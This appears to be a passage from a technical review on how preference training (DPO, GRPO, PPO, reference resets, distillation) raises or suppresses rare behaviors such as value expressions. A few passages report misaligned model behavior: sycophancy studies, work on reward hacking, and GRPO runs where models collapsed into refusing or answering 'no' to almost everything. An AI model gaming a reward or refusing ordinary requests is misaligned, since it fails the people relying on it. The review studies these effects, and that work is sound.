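By the rule of three, the 0.00% entries in the quotation experiment show only that the probability was probably below 0.03%. For the suppressed mathematics model, with 128 samples, the upper limit is 2.3%. As Qu points out, sampling alone cannot distinguish a very small probability from zero. A behavior's first appearance after training therefore does not show that training created it.

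Scoring the quotation directly would have given a lower bound on the probability for each model that never produced it. Wu and colleagues did something similar with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. On the three OlympiadBench questions that only the trained ProRL model solved, the starting model already gave the tokens of these solutions a fairly high average probability, about 71% (a geometric mean). Training raised it to 78%. But at 71% per token, a 1,000-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁹, which is too low to be a useful bound.

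The result also depends on what the checker accepts. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often gave usable answers in the wrong format, with fractions in a different notation or digits without spaces, and rewrote the checking rules to accept them. Under the original rules, some of these answers would have counted as failures, and training that only taught the format would have seemed to create a new ability.

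### From checkable answers to values

The quotation is the closest of these targets to a value expression. It is short and takes no skill, so it was rare only because the models had little tendency to write it, whereas a long proof can be spoiled by one wrong step. But a model can recommend prayer or defend individual choice in many ways, so a value expression may be easier to find by sampling than a fixed sentence of the same length, which has only one acceptable wording.

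The rewards differ more. A checker gives the target a reward of 1 and everything else 0, so once the target appears, training always pushes toward it. Labelers may prefer a value expression only slightly, or disagree about it, and a learned reward model may score it wrongly. The successes with checkers show what training can do when it reliably rewards a rare behavior, a more favorable condition than most preference data provides.

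Solving a question once in 8,192 attempts is useful in mathematics because a checker can pick out the correct answer. Someone asking for advice usually reads one response, so the single-attempt rate is the relevant measure for values. That rate generally rose in these experiments when the target appeared often enough to earn rewards. The losses at large numbers of attempts still matter for a minority view that the model expresses only occasionally, because they show that training can remove rare responses that would remain if its objective were optimized exactly.

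A model may describe a religious tradition accurately and give sensible everyday advice, yet almost never give advice from within that tradition. If these two skills combine no more easily than F and G did in Qu's experiment, testing them separately would overestimate how readily preference training could produce such advice.

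## How rare are particular value expressions, and can preference training raise them?

Some value expressions are uncommon in chat models' answers, but frequent enough that an exponential tilt could make them common. On everyday prompts, roughly 4% of chat models' responses lean toward traditional values and 9% toward security. Preference training on ordinary comparisons has usually changed such rates very little, because few of the comparisons pair responses that express different values. When researchers supplied comparisons that did, some methods changed the rates substantially.

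### What people prefer and what models write

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared people's preferences with models' responses along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (such as religion, family and deference to authority) to secular-rational values (such as reason and individual choice). The second runs from survival values (which emphasize economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as autonomy and diversity).

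The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom," and picked one of four responses. For most prompts, two responses were at opposite ends of one of these dimensions, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Preferences varied widely within every country. People chose the default in between 35% of cases (India) and 61% (the United States), and the main analysis leaves these cases out. Because the default usually leaned secular-rational or toward self-expression, leaving it out removes a duplicate option on one side, but it also discards many people's first choice.

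The researchers then had 21 chat models answer the same prompts 20 times each. GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and the scores matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Some models moved toward traditional and survival values when they answered in Hindi.

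Preference data often contain up to four responses per prompt. Across the 21 models, an average of 15% of such sets included at least one traditional response, and 30% included at least one survival response. Raising the sampling temperature did not consistently increase these shares. Asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any particular value, raised the shares to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival responses.

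If the four ordinary responses are independent and every prompt is alike, the rate per response, p, follows from

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

which gives p of about 4% for traditional values. The same calculation gives about 9% for survival values. If a few prompts produce most of the traditional responses, the average rate is higher, though it cannot exceed 15%. The true rate could also be lower, because GPT-4o agreed with hand labels on only about 80% of the English comparisons between traditional and secular-rational responses. Misjudged answers could therefore account for much of a 4% rate.

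Asking for diverse values must raise the average rate of traditional responses to at least 15%, since a single traditional response makes up a quarter of a set of four. That is at least 1.4 nats higher in log-odds than 4%, and it comes from changing only the prompt. The models could already write such responses but seldom did so by default.

### Values in pretrained models

These percentages come from models that were already instruction-tuned, so they are not base-model rates. Base-model rates are harder to measure because a base model often continues a question instead of answering it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did not score their base models' opinions before further training. They began every training sequence with supervised fine-tuning because the models first had to learn to answer a multiple-choice question with an option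 number.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 survey queries to each of 106 base and chat models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of the most uniform national group. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues note that models' survey answers often differ from the values in their open-ended writing. This narrow spread therefore does not measure how likely a model is to express a particular value in ordinary advice.

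Research on sycophancy suggests that how often a base model expresses a value on a given prompt may be a poor guide to how often it does so after further training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures how often models give in to a user's stated opinion, in 29 model families from pretraining to release. The overall rate rose in some families and fell in others, with a median change of 0.11. But the questions on which a base model gave in bore almost no resemblance to those on which the released model did, with a median similarity of 0.03 on a scale where the released model scores 1. If values behave the same way, a base model and its released version could express a value equally often overall, but on different prompts.

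### Training with and without contrasting responses

To test whether preference training could make each value more common, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used 5,463 training prompts and 608 test prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. They made three versions of the training data, each with different candidate responses: ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and responses generated with the request for diverse values. GPT-4o then chose the response that best fitted a target value, in place of labelers who all wanted that value.

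They tried four methods on an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Prompt steering put ten examples of chosen responses in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate the chosen responses, and DPO and GRPO each started from the fine-tuned model. The table gives win rates on the test prompts for the two rarer values, with the smaller model first in each cell. A win means the adapted model's response fitted the target value better than the original model's, so 50% means no change on average.

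| Target and method | One model, ordinary samples | 21 models, ordinary samples | One model, diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, prompt steering | 49.0% / 50.5% | 51.1% / 51.6% | 52.5% / 58.5% |
| Traditional, SFT | 49.5% / 50.2% | 56.3% / 54.1% | 69.6% / 70.8% |
| Traditional, DPO | 48.9% / 49.8% | 56.3% / 52.9% | 81.2% / 81.6% |
| Traditional, GRPO | 51.2% / 61.6% | 58.3% / 58.9% | 82.7% / 79.4% |
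| Survival, prompt steering | 40.1% / 43.3% | 49.4% / 52.3% | 42.8% / 53.0% |
| Survival, SFT | 46.9% / 52.2% | 61.4% / 60.0% | 73.9% / 78.4% |
| Survival, DPO | 50.9% / 58.1% | 61.6% / 60.0% | 80.8% / 85.2% |
| Survival, GRPO | 49.2% / 57.3% | 65.0% / 62.2% | 79.6% / 88.4% |

Training on ordinary samples from 21 models produced win rates of 60% to 65% for survival values, so the researchers' conclusion that every method fails on ordinary samples is a little too strong. But asking one model for diverse values worked much better than sampling from 21 models. It also helped with values that the models already expressed. For self-expression, the smaller model's win rate after DPO was 67.6% with ordinary samples from one model and 95.8% with diverse ones. A preference for a common value is also hard to learn if the data contain few alternatives to it.

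These win rates do not measure how often the trained models express a value. A response can win by being slightly more traditional than the original, so an 81% win rate does not mean that 81% of responses are traditional.

The tilt formula allows much larger changes than the runs on ordinary samples achieved. Raising a behavior from 4% to 50% requires adding 3.2 nats to its log-odds. At β = 0.05, the value in most of the DPO runs, a reward gap equivalent to a 60% preference would add 8.1 nats, and GPT-4o favored the target value far more consistently than that. So these runs failed at starting rates far above those at which the log-odds bound would rule out success.

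The main obstacle was a shortage of comparisons. If 4% of responses are traditional, a random pair contains one traditional response and one other response with probability

2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 8%

Survival values appear in 9% of responses, so in about 16% of pairs exactly one response expresses them. Variation between prompts can hardly raise this share. In the remaining pairs, both responses or neither express the values, so those pairs show little about whether labelers prefer them. When several responses tied for best, the researchers chose one arbitrarily, which added random labels.

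Their method pairs the best of four responses with each of the other three, which uses rare responses more efficiently. At a 4% rate, about 15% of such pairs contain the contrast, or roughly 2,000 of the 15,000 training pairs, if the PRISM prompts resemble the everyday ones. Useful comparisons were therefore scarce but probably not absent. The strongest evidence that this scarcity limited training is that changing the candidate responses, while keeping the same prompts, judge and training methods, removed most of the failure.

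A lack of contrast explains the GRPO results less well, because GRPO generates its own responses. The smaller model trained for 100 to 300 rounds, each with eight groups of four responses. If 4% of responses were traditional, between 120 and 360 of these groups should have contained at least one. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, about 80 successful groups were enough for nine runs in ten, though this threshold depends on the training recipe.

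The GRPO reward may have been part of the problem. It was based on comparing each new response with a randomly chosen candidate from the dataset. When the target was traditional or survival values and the candidates were ordinary samples, models tended to collapse into refusals. With the 21-model data and a low β, some models answered "no" to almost everything. The reward evidently favored these answers, and the researchers had to use β values as high as 0.4 to prevent the collapse. GRPO also started from a better point on the diverse data, because earlier fine-tuning had already made the target value more common.

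### Stances before and after preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that models expressed, from the base model onward. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They asked each model 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration, and collected five free-form responses per question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic.

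Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. The 3-billion-parameter Llama became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and most of this change came in the first 9% of training. When trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach values, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, many of them refusals, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

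Preference training on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, had a smaller effect. With UltraFeedback, DPO changed the probability of each stance on abortion, immigration and climate action by at most 13 points. SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, made responses 27 points more supportive of climate action, although Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference training as minimal.

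The changes were probably small because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. A reward learned from such pairs gives different stances nearly equal scores, and tilting doesn't change the ratio of probabilities between responses with equal rewards.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with much larger differences in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive response was always the preferred one in one version of the dataset, and the opposing response was in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed, in percentage points, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on WildChat.

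| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

Preference training can therefore make an uncommon stance dominant. A 90-point rise in opposition to abortion means that it started at 10% or less and ended at 90% or more. That requires a log-odds increase of at least about 5.9 nats, nearly twice the increase required to raise a traditional response from 4% to 50%.

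Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and they did find larger changes when they weakened it. But the penalty can't explain the difference between PPO and DPO, since its weight was 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. The learning rate was 20 times lower for PPO, and PPO also had to learn from the model's own responses, which were mostly neutral after training on WildChat. In models fine-tuned on the more opinionated Alpaca data, PPO raised opposition to abortion by 35 points and opposition to progressive economic policies by 54. (The published changes for Llama and Qwen on Alpaca are identical in every cell, so one set is probably a copying error.)

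The DPO runs may also not have reached the ideal solution. Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger β allowed larger changes in stance, but under the tilt formula a larger β should keep the model closer to the reference.

### When raters disagree

GPT-4o acted as a single labeler with fixed wishes, but a real group of raters often disagrees about values. One might hope that preference training would then reproduce the split, so that a view preferred by 40% of raters appears in about 40% of responses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the standard objective generally does not do this. For two responses, the tilt formula gives

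final odds = reference odds × (rater odds)^(1/β)

At β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gives the two responses equal probability. If the reference model favors one response, the trained model favors that response more than the raters do. With no penalty, the best model gives the majority's response every time, even if the majority is only 51%.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the trained model almost never gives the response that a minority prefers, even if the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. They emphasize the role of reference models that already strongly favor one response, but a small β has a similar effect because it magnifies any majority among the raters.

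Suppose an expression of a value has a 4% probability before preference training, and raters compare it with the usual alternative. The table shows its probability after training for different shares of raters who prefer it.

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.7% | 0.07% | 0.001% |
| 45% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 55% | 4.8% | 24% | 70% |
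| 60% | 5.9% | 71% | 99% |

At β = 0.1, raising support from 40% to 60% of raters increases a value's final probability by a factor of nearly 1,000. With 40% support, its log-odds fall from −3.2 to −7.2 and the value would practically disappear, while with 60% support they rise to 0.9 and it would become the usual answer.

Every positive β makes the expression that 40% of raters prefer rarer than its initial 4%. At β = 0.113, the one that 60% prefer would appear 60% of the time. The choice of raters can therefore matter more than how rare the value was at first. If a developer recruits raters from a group in which 60% prefer the expression instead of 40%, the same training makes it common.

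Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much less extreme. However, these results are about individual responses, whose probabilities depend heavily on length. They don't measure the total probability of all the responses that express a value.

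Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so the ideal solution no longer depends on the reference model's probabilities. Each response's probability is then proportional to exp(reward), and any two responses appear in the same ratio as raters would choose between them. Applying this directly made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text, because nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model had not learned to reject them. A modified version applies the bonus only to responses that are plausible enough under the reference model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

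Even this method matches preferences between responses rather than between values. If raters like two values equally but one has ten times as many plausible wordings, the ideal solution expresses that value ten times as often.

### Training on mixed opinions

Liu and colleagues came close to directly testing the rater example. They selected survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then trained three base models on data in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained some models further with DPO, GRPO or both.

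On questions the training data covered, every sequence of methods produced models whose answers agreed with the larger group more often than the data did. Supervised fine-tuning alone had this effect too, so exponential tilting can't be the only cause. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

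The effect of further training on existing preferences fits the tilt formula better. The Llama models initially ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic in their answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought all of them near an even split. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they began, as the formula predicts when both answers earn the same reward. DPO undid a strong preference only when a clear majority of the data favored the other side. In an ideal tilt at β = 0.1, for example, a model that gives one answer 99% of the time would need data that favor the other answer 61% of the time to reach an even split.

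Some models trained with GRPO never returned to an even split, whatever mixture of opinions the final stage used. An ideal tilt could have moved them, but a model that nearly always gives the same answer rarely produces the different rewards that GRPO learns from.

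## Which changes to training reach behaviors that a single tilt leaves rare?

A behavior can stay rare after preference training because its initial probability is too low for the given reward gap and β to make it common, or because training never samples it. Resetting the reference model addresses the first problem, partial rewards and prompts address the second, and demonstrations address both.

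### Resetting the reference model

In a reference reset, developers replace the reference model with the latest trained model, then continue training with the penalty measured from the new starting point. Suppose every round reaches its ideal solution. The first round makes each response's probability proportional to ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The second round starts from that distribution and multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds, the distribution is

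**ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) / Z**

Tilting a model k times with the same reward and β, and resetting the reference to the latest model after each round, gives the same result as a single tilt at β/k. A behavior with zero probability stays at zero, but the most that training can add to any other behavior's log-odds grows with the number of rounds. Readers therefore can't calculate that maximum from a published β unless the developers also state how often they reset the reference.

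Suppose a behavior starts with a probability of one in 10,000, its reward is 1 higher than that of its alternatives, and β is 1. Each round of tilting then adds 1 nat to the behavior's log-odds.

| Exact rounds | Equivalent single β | Probability of the behavior | Samples for a 95% chance of one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03% | 11,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
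| 5 | 0.2 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 23% | 12 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 69% | 3 |

A single tilt at β = 0.1 gives the same final probability, 69%, but it multiplies the behavior's odds by 22,000 in one step. With resets, each round multiplies them by only 2.7, and later rounds sample from a model that shows the behavior more often. The first round still samples the behavior at its original rate.

Huang and colleagues prove how quickly exact rounds approach the highest possible reward. Let C be the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the base model's probability of giving a best response. After k rounds, the expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most

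β · ln C / k

In the example, C is 10,000, so the shortfall after ten rounds can be at most 0.92. The actual shortfall is 0.31, because the model still gives the lower-reward alternatives 31% of the time.

Real training only approximates each round. Huang and colleagues show that nearly the same guarantee holds, with ln(2C) in place of ln C, if each round ends close enough to its target. In the example, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 takes 100 rounds, each ending within only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ nats of its target. This accuracy also guarantees that, on at least 79% of prompts, every model along the way gives the best responses at least half as often as the base model did, which rules out coverage collapse on those prompts.

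They also bound the number of samples for a simplified version of PPO with resets, using a model that adjusts only a linear layer on fixed features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to C and to the inverse cube of the allowed shortfall, so it is still about a thousand times larger for a behavior that is a thousand times rarer. Resets prevent training from losing a behavior that the base model can produce, but they don't make the first example easier to find.

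Training can also reset the reference model without a separate KL term in the objective. As Huang and colleagues describe them, the methods used to train the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 fit β times the log-ratio between the new and current models to each response's reward minus a baseline. The current model serves as the reference, and it changes every round.

Experiments on summarizing Reddit posts suggest that resetting the reference model can help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a fixed reference model to GRPO with regular resets. It used a separate reward model to measure how often each trained model's summary beat a reference summary.

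| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β that Ackermann and colleagues tried did as well as the resets. Since k rounds of resets, each solved exactly, have the same solution as one tilt at β/k, the advantage must come from how training proceeds. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to continued training after the reward levels off, which moves the model to regions where the learned reward is more accurate. On general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. None of these tests measured a rare behavior.

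*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) is closer to that case because it gradually trains a model to reason almost entirely in a target language. It reports that performance drops substantially without resets, but the researchers also removed the KL penalty in that comparison, so the drop may not be due to the missing resets alone.

Ackermann and colleagues note that resets require many more gradient steps. Resets also compound errors in the reward. If a reward model scores an unwanted behavior 0.5 too high, one round at β = 1 adds 0.5 nats to the behavior's log-odds, and ten rounds add 5 nats.

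### Rewarding partial progress

Some behaviors are rare because they require several unlikely steps in a row. Li and Liu describe them as lying behind barriers that ordinary sampling can't reliably cross. If a response needs ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, the complete response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If only the complete response is rewarded, training would need about 30 billion samples for a 95% chance of at least one success.

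The first step, however, appears on average once in ten samples, and 29 samples give it a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If developers reward that step until the model takes it reliably, the second step becomes just as easy to find, and the same applies to each later step. Finding every step once then takes about 100 samples in total, because the waiting times add instead of multiplying. Learning a step takes many more samples than finding it once, but the total still grows linearly with the number of steps, not exponentially.

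Splitting a reward into parts does not strengthen the tilt. Suppose a complete response requires ten steps, each with a probability of 10%, and the total reward is 1. At β = 0.1, rewarding only the complete response raises its probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the ideal solution. Rewarding each step with 0.1 instead raises each step's probability to 23%, and the probability of all ten is only 5 × 10⁻⁷. At β = 0.01, the step rewards raise each step above 99.9% and the complete response above 99%. Partial rewards solve the sampling problem, but the developer still needs a small enough β or a larger total reward. This fits the experiment by Sun and colleagues with an invented programming language, in which partial credit worked as a warm-up for a reward on complete solutions.

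Someone must know the steps in advance to reward partial progress, and *P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that designing such rewards requires expert knowledge of the particular task. When the target behavior is expressing a value, it may be unclear what counts as partial progress. A reward for mentioning a religious tradition could produce a model that mentions traditions everywhere without ever giving advice from within one.

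### Training under a prompt

An instruction changes the distribution that training samples from. Suppose a model gives advice from within a religious tradition once in a million responses by default, but once in five when an instruction asks for it. A batch of 1,000 responses with the instruction would contain about 200 such responses. In experiments by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, asking for diverse values had a similar but smaller effect.

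The model must then learn to show the behavior without the instruction. One solution is to generate responses with the instruction but compute the updates as if the model had answered the original prompt alone. Lu and colleagues do this for mathematics questions that a model answers correctly at most once in six attempts. A language model proposes new instructions based on the failed attempts, and a search keeps those that help solve the most questions. The model being trained then answers the hard questions with these instructions, and training raises the probability of the correct answers given only the original question.

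In a test of this step, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 65.2% on six mathematics benchmarks. When the updates kept the instruction in the prompt, the average was 55.6%, below the 60.5% of ordinary GRPO. The model had apparently learned to rely on instructions that the tests did not include.

Searching for instructions was also a better use of samples than drawing more responses per question. On another set of 5,000 questions, GRPO scored 54.8% with six responses per question and 54.7% with twelve. With six responses and evolved instructions, the model scored 63.0%. The search used up to 10,000 extra responses per pass through the data, or two per question.

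The method has a safeguard that could block very rare behaviors. Tokens that are likely with the instruction but extremely unlikely without it can make training unstable, so Lu and colleagues ignore any token for which the ratio of the two probabilities is below 0.01 or above 10. If the religious advice depends on one opening token that has a probability of 20% with the instruction and one in a million without it, the safeguard discards that token. The safeguard raised the average score in six of eight comparisons and lowered it in two.

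Context distillation needs no reward. A copy of the model that sees the instruction acts as a teacher, and the student learns to give the same token probabilities without seeing it. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) writes the loss as the average, over positions in a response, of

KL(teacher's next-token distribution with the instruction ‖ student's next-token distribution without it)

The responses can come from the teacher or from the student. In either case, a student that matches the teacher perfectly gives the religious advice in one in five responses, even without the instruction. It also copies everything else the instruction changed, such as tone or length.

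The direction of this divergence matters for rare behaviors. Suppose the opening token above has probability 0.2 under the teacher and 10⁻⁶ under the student. With the loss just given, the gradient raises the token's softmax score in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.2, even if the student never samples the token. If the KL divergence instead runs from student to teacher, the gradient is multiplied by the student's probability and falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 16,000 times weaker, for the same reason that a policy gradient is weak for a rare response.

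In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this reversed direction on the student's own responses. They report that it taught models the behavior encoded in system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) with higher task accuracy than other methods, and better preserved abilities outside the training tasks. Training on the teacher's responses first would probably help with a behavior that the student almost never begins by itself.

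Prompting does not change the ideal solution if a KL penalty still compares the trained model with the original reference model on the original prompt. In that case, the tilt still starts from a probability of one in a million. Lu and colleagues used no KL penalty. A developer who wants a penalty can first distill the instruction into the model and use the distilled model as the reference, so that the tilt starts from one in five.

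### Demonstrations

Demonstrations are example responses written by people or other models. They can show a behavior that the model being trained would practically never sample. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes

−ln q(demonstration | prompt)

where q is the model's probability of that response. The loss is finite whenever this probability is positive. It is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million response and 69 nats for a response with probability 10⁻³⁰. Each demonstration also gives a strong push when the response is rare. In the earlier two-response model, imitation raises the behavior's log-odds at the rate 1 − p, compared with p(1 − p) for the policy gradient.

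Averaged over the data, this loss equals the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, plus a constant, so it is lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrations' distribution. If 1% of the demonstrations for a kind of prompt show some behavior, the ideal model shows it 1% of the time on those prompts, whether its starting probability was one in a thousand or one in a billion. Unlike in a tilt, the starting probability doesn't affect this endpoint, though it does affect how long training takes.

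Even a small share of demonstrations can make later preference training easier. If fine-tuning raises a one-in-a-million behavior to 1% and the fine-tuned model becomes the reference, labelers need to prefer the behavior about 61% of the time, rather than about 80%, for preference training at β = 0.1 to raise it to 50%.

Li and Liu also express fine-tuning as a tilt, with an implied reward of β times the log of the ratio between the demonstrations' probability of a response and the base model's. They describe this reward as growing without bound as the base model's probability approaches zero, and treat that singularity as the boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one. But the reward is infinite only when the probability is exactly zero, which standard language models never assign, so this boundary does not separate rare behaviors from new ones in practice. They make a more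 useful point that what fine-tuning can teach depends on where the demonstrations come from, and that it does not help discover a behavior the demonstrations never show.

In Qu's experiment, which gives the best evidence among those described earlier, a few hundred mixed examples let later reinforcement learning combine two operations that most of the models had otherwise failed to combine. Imitating difficult reasoning can be less effective. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on up to two correct solutions per problem from a stronger model. Its average score rose from 45.9% to 50.1% on one dataset and 47.9% on another, while GRPO reached 54.8% and 60.5%. Expressing a value usually requires less new skill than solving a competition problem, but people or other models still have to write good examples, and a narrow set may teach their wording along with the value.

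### A bonus for rare responses

When a rare response and a common one earn the same reward, no β changes their ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues remove this limit with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives rare good responses a bonus. They choose a threshold for a good response and an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Every good response y then gets the reward

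r(z) + β · [ln ref(z) − ln ref(y)]

In the tilt formula, the bonus cancels the reference probability:

ref(y) · exp(r(z)/β) · ref(z)/ref(y) = ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

The right-hand side is the same for every good response, so all of them end with equal probability. Suppose a checker accepts only two answers, one with probability 10% and the other with probability one in a million. At β = 0.1, the rare answer gets a bonus of 1.15, and each answer ends at almost 50%.

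In practice, the algorithm takes its anchor from the current batch and gives bonuses only to responses in that batch, so it cannot reward an answer that training never samples. Like the remedy of Xiao and colleagues, it also works on responses rather than behaviors, so it favors values with a larger number of acceptable wordings.

GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on picking 1 or 2 at random, where ordinary training had nearly always collapsed to one answer. Many runs with MARA gave the two answers about equally often and still learned the required format. They also trained a small Qwen3 chat model and scored it with a reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, a related algorithm. MARA averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer and GRPO 3.96, a difference smaller than the standard error. A version with the reversed KL penalty did better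 on both measures, at 1.60 and 4.62. But all the trained models' answers were less varied than the original model's by a measure based on meaning.

The bonus adds little computation, since training with a KL penalty already calculates the reference probabilities. The main risk is a badly chosen threshold or an inaccurate reward model, because among responses that score just above the threshold, stranger ones get larger bonuses.

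### Adding a second reference model

It might seem that a second reference model would widen the range of behaviors that training can reach, since one model may readily produce what the other does not. Under the usual penalty it has the opposite effect on support. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution when the objective subtracts a weighted average of the KL divergences from several reference models. With two models and equal weights, the ideal solution is

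√(ref₁(y) · ref₂(y)) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

If either model gives a response zero probability, the product is zero, so the support is the intersection of the two models' supports. This happens because the penalty includes the divergence from each model, and one infinite term makes the whole penalty infinite.

When neither model gives a response exactly zero probability, the combined reference averages the two models' log-probabilities. Suppose a response has probability 10% under a specialized model and one in a million under a general one, and both models give the remaining probability to the same alternative. The combined reference then gives the response a probability of about one in 3,000. That is a much better starting point than the general model alone, but far below the 5% that an ordinary average would give.

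The result can be worse for a behavior with many wordings. Two models might each show the behavior 10% of the time but use no wording in common. Every wording then has zero probability under one of them, so the combined reference never shows the behavior.

Reversing the KL divergences avoids this. The solution then depends on the ordinary weighted average of the reference models, which gives nonzero probability to every response that at least one of them can produce. These results are mathematical and do not show how well either version works with real language models. Both versions require calculating probabilities under every reference model during training. A developer who only wants the specialized model's behavior can fine-tune on its responses instead.

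## Can training raise a behavior it never sampled?

Training can make a behavior more common without ever sampling it, because the same parameters produce a model's responses to every prompt. In several experiments, training on one narrow subject changed how models behaved on unrelated subjects, in ways that the training data never showed. These results undermine a tempting argument that preference training cannot instill a rare value:

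1. Preference training moves a model to the exponential tilt of its reference model.
2. A value is a set of outputs, so a model has a value to the extent that it produces those outputs.
3. On the training prompts, the probability of those outputs is negligible.
4. Therefore, preference training cannot instill the value.

If "negligible" means too low for the reward gap and β to overcome, the conclusion holds for the training prompts. It extends to other prompts only if training on one prompt doesn't affect the rest. The tilt formula applies to each prompt separately, but training a neural network on one prompt can also change its outputs on others.

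### What the tilt leaves open

The tilt formula applies to each prompt separately, and the objective averages reward and penalty over only the training prompts. The objective therefore doesn't favor any behavior on other prompts. The model's behavior on those prompts depends on how training happened to change the shared parameters.

Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for this effect, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to models that refuse harmless requests. After a small training step on prompt x and response y, the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens of a response to another prompt, x′, change by approximately

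−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores on the training prompt. K measures how much changing the parameters to alter the scores on x also alters the scores on x′. The term A converts score changes into log-probability changes by subtracting the average change. If K is zero, the two prompts are independent, as the tilt formula assumes.

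Transfer between prompts can therefore make very rare responses more likely. When a policy gradient acts on a rare response directly, the response's low probability slows the update. In the formula above, the size of the update depends on the training prompt, where the rewarded response may be common. If a step raises a token's score on x′ by 0.1 more than the average, the token becomes about 10% more likely, whether its probability started at one in a hundred or one in a billion. A hundred such steps would add about 10 nats to its log-probability.

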